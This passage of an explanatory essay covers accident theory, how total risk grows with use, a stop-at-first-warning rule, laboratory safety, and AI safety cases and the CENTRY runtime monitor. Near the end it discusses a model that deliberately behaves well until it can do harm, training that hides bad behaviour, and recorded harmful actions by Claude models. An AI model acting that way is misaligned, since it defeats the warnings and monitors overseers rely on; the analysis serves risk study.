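The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresees. Tight coupling means one step follows another too quickly for operators to work out what is happening. Extra safety devices may help, but they also add parts that can interact. Fixing the cause of the last accident therefore does little to prevent the next, which will come from a different combination of faults.

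Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check one another's work, rewarded staff for reporting mistakes, and let whoever knew most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Critics answered that few organisations have an aircraft carrier's money and opportunities for practice. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the American nuclear forces, which had seemed a good example of high reliability, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

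Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree less when the question is about rates. Perrow argued that accidents will happen eventually, which is true of any constant hazard above zero. The Berkeley group argued that good organisations can make that hazard very low. Both claims could be true of the same aircraft carrier. The two sides still disagree about whether people can learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones. Aviation's record supports the Berkeley group, while the Shuttle's supports Vaughan.

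Nuclear power is a less clear case. Wheatley and colleagues note that better control of complex systems often suppresses small accidents but leads to more or larger extreme ones. They ask whether this explains the pattern since 1980, but they can't tell from their data. Operators also began to report more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median loss even if nothing else changed.

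### When use grows faster than the rate falls

According to *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016), a yearly major accident risk of one in 10,000 per reactor means one accident every 25 years, on average, in a fleet of 400. If the fleet doubled, the risk per reactor would have to halve to keep accidents from becoming more frequent.

Suppose an accident rate falls by 7% a year, as the risk of death in aviation did, while use grows by 10%. The number of accidents then rises by 2.3% a year. After thirty years the accident rate is 89% lower, but there are twice as many accidents. At that rate of improvement, the number of accidents falls only if use grows by less than about 7.5% a year.

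Rapid growth also brings experience faster, so the accident rate may fall sooner. Suppose every doubling of total experience cuts the rate by 20%. If use doubles each year, total experience will soon double each year too, so the rate will fall by 20% a year while the number of accidents grows by 60% a year. The number would fall only if each doubling cut the rate by more than half. The estimates for AI incidents in the previous section showed the same pattern, with fewer incidents per use but nearly four times as many in total.

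An airline passenger is safer today than in 1970, regardless of how many other people fly. But if a single accident anywhere could start a pandemic, everyone's risk depends on the total number of accidents.

### Stopping at the first small failure

An organisation can limit the total risk from repeated use if it halts the activity for good at the first warning, meaning a minor failure that staff can see. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe on each use and q the chance of such a minor failure. The uses are independent, and at most one of these events happens on each use.

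A catastrophe on the first use has probability p. To have one on the second use instead, the first must pass without either event, which has probability 1 − p − q. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any minor failure is therefore:

p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p ÷ (p + q)

With p at one in a million and q at one in 10,000, the total risk under the rule is 0.99%, however many uses follow. Without the rule, it would reach 63% after a million uses and keep rising. On average, the activity stops after about 9,900 uses, so the organisation must fix the problem to continue.

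The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the ratio of p to q. Making both ten times smaller delays the stop but leaves that chance at 0.99%. If engineers make minor failures ten times rarer without reducing the danger behind them, the chance rises to 9.1%, so fewer small failures can be a bad sign.

The limit depends on staff seeing the warning, stopping at once and fixing the problem before they restart. The table shows what happens when one of these steps fails.

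| Change to the example | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Staff notice only one minor failure in ten | 9.1% |
| The activity continues for 100,000 uses after the warning | 10.4% |
| One system in ten never gives a warning | 10.9% |
| The organisation stops and restarts without a fix, for 70 rounds | 50% |

A system that never gives a warning will run until it causes a catastrophe. If one system in ten is like this, the chance that a system causes a catastrophe before giving any warning is 10.9%, but a calculation using the average warning rate across all systems gives 1.1%. The same problem arises if engineers fix the cause of the minor failures and leave the serious fault in place, because they have then removed the warning.

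Restarting without a real repair brings back the same risk. If each repair has a 50% chance of removing the danger and otherwise changes nothing, the total risk over any number of restarts is 2%. If only one repair in ten works, it is 9%. Partial repairs can also limit the total risk, but only if p keeps falling relative to q. If each repair halves p and leaves q unchanged, the total risk levels off at about 2%. If each repair halves both, every round carries the same 0.99% risk, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

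After the Columbia accident, NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years. Reviewers quoted by SpaceRef wrote that NASA should have understood why foam came off the external tank before committing to an early launch date, and that this date then drove many of its decisions. On the first flight back, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam. It missed the orbiter, but NASA grounded the fleet for another year.

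### Laboratories and successive AI models

Pathogen laboratories have many small failures to learn from. Only one in 58 of the releases reported to the American select-agent programme involved an infection, so a laboratory's first report would usually come before anyone was infected. A laboratory that stopped work after every spill or needle injury and fixed the cause could therefore prevent many infections.

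Investigators find no direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections, so there is often no warning to act on. The US Defense Department laboratory that sent out live anthrax for twelve years had no visible failure to prompt it to stop. A pause at one laboratory helps others only if they hear about the problem. Stopping every laboratory after each report of a release isn't practical, since the American programme received almost two such reports a week.

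Learning from experience is more likely to reduce ordinary laboratory infections than the risk from a new potential pandemic pathogen. Needle injuries and the precautions against them change little from year to year, but a newly created virus may spread in a way that past accidents gave nobody a reason to expect.

AI developers have some advantages over laboratories in learning from experience. Their models make many small mistakes, the company can record every action, and one update can reach every copy of a model. But a busy service leaves little time to stop, since 100,000 uses of ChatGPT take less than four seconds. People also miss recorded failures, such as the Claude break-in of January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August.

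The larger problem is that developers keep replacing their AI models, and a long clean record for an old model could mislead people about its successor. Similarly, Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted. This is because those assessments usually describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already removed.

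Experience can carry over to a new design, though. The American Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches. Its successor, Delta, kept much of the design but replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues found that most of Thor's unexpected risks were gone by Delta's first flight. AI developers can similarly reuse their tests, monitoring and access controls. Keeping the proven parts of the model itself is harder, since further training can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Even so, when Anthropic recreated incidents, newer Claude models took fewer harmful actions than some older ones, but not in every scenario.

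In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers justify each deployment with a structured argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would cover a limited period, and regulators would reassess the system before extending that period. Auditors would keep checking the argument and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it. This resembles the stop-and-fix rule, except that a flaw in the argument could trigger a stop even without a failure.

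The time limit alone doesn't limit the total risk. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk threshold. If regulators allow that much risk in each period, the total over fifty independent periods is 4.9%. The paper also discusses two problems described earlier, in which warnings may never come: rare inputs that the tests miss, and a model that deliberately behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do harm. For such a model, q is close to zero and the stop-and-fix rule offers almost no protection. Training a model until it no longer makes visible mistakes could create the same problem if the training hides bad behaviour instead of removing its cause.

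### Guaranteeing a risk budget

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that would monitor an AI model throughout its use and intervene before its risk got too high. The system would use the model's inputs and outputs to estimate hidden levels of risk from the model's data, hardware and algorithms, each of which would have its own risk budget. If an estimate got too high, the system could restrict the model's tools or computing power, switch to a safer model or require human approval.

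Their main guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, T. It promises that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, all three risks will stay within budget at every step. To get it, they divide the allowed failure probability δ among the three risks and all the steps. If the shares are equal, the chance of a breach for each risk at each step must be at most:

δ ÷ (3T)

The shares add up to at most δ, and the guarantee holds even if breaches tend to happen together rather than independently. But with δ at 5% and T at 1,000, each share is only one in 60,000. CENTRY's estimates of the chance of a breach must be accurate to within that margin, and some permitted intervention must always be strong enough to keep the chance that low. By the rule of three, it would take about 180,000 independent steps without a breach to support a risk that low. Testing is even harder than this suggests, because the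 true risks are hidden and nobody can simply count the breaches.

The budget also limits the risk at each step, not the total risk. Suppose the only possible harm is one kind of accident, and the combined budget allows a one in a million chance of it per step. A model that stayed exactly at that limit would comply with the budget but have a 63% chance of at least one accident over a million independent steps.

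For operation without an end date, Banerjee and Raju measure how far the estimated risks exceed their limits, square each excess and add them up to get V. They assume that CENTRY's interventions reduce V on average:

expected next V ≤ (1 − α) × current V + ε

α is the share of the excess that the interventions remove at each step, and ε is the most that new disturbances add back. In the long run, the average V is at most ε/α. If α is 10% and ε is 0.001, V can stay at 0.01 forever, which is equivalent to one risk rating staying 0.1 above its limit on a scale from 0 to 1.

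The excess disappears only if the disturbances are zero or shrink fast enough that their expected sum over all time is finite, much like the condition for bounded total risk. Each new model, tool or group of users could bring a new disturbance, so a service that keeps changing may never meet this condition. The result is about CENTRY's own ratings, so it applies to the true risks only if those ratings are accurate. Banerjee and Raju describe these as strong conditions that someone would have to verify for each system. They haven't yet tested CENTRY on a real system, and they invented the numbers in their worked example, which is about an assistant that gives doctors information on medicines.
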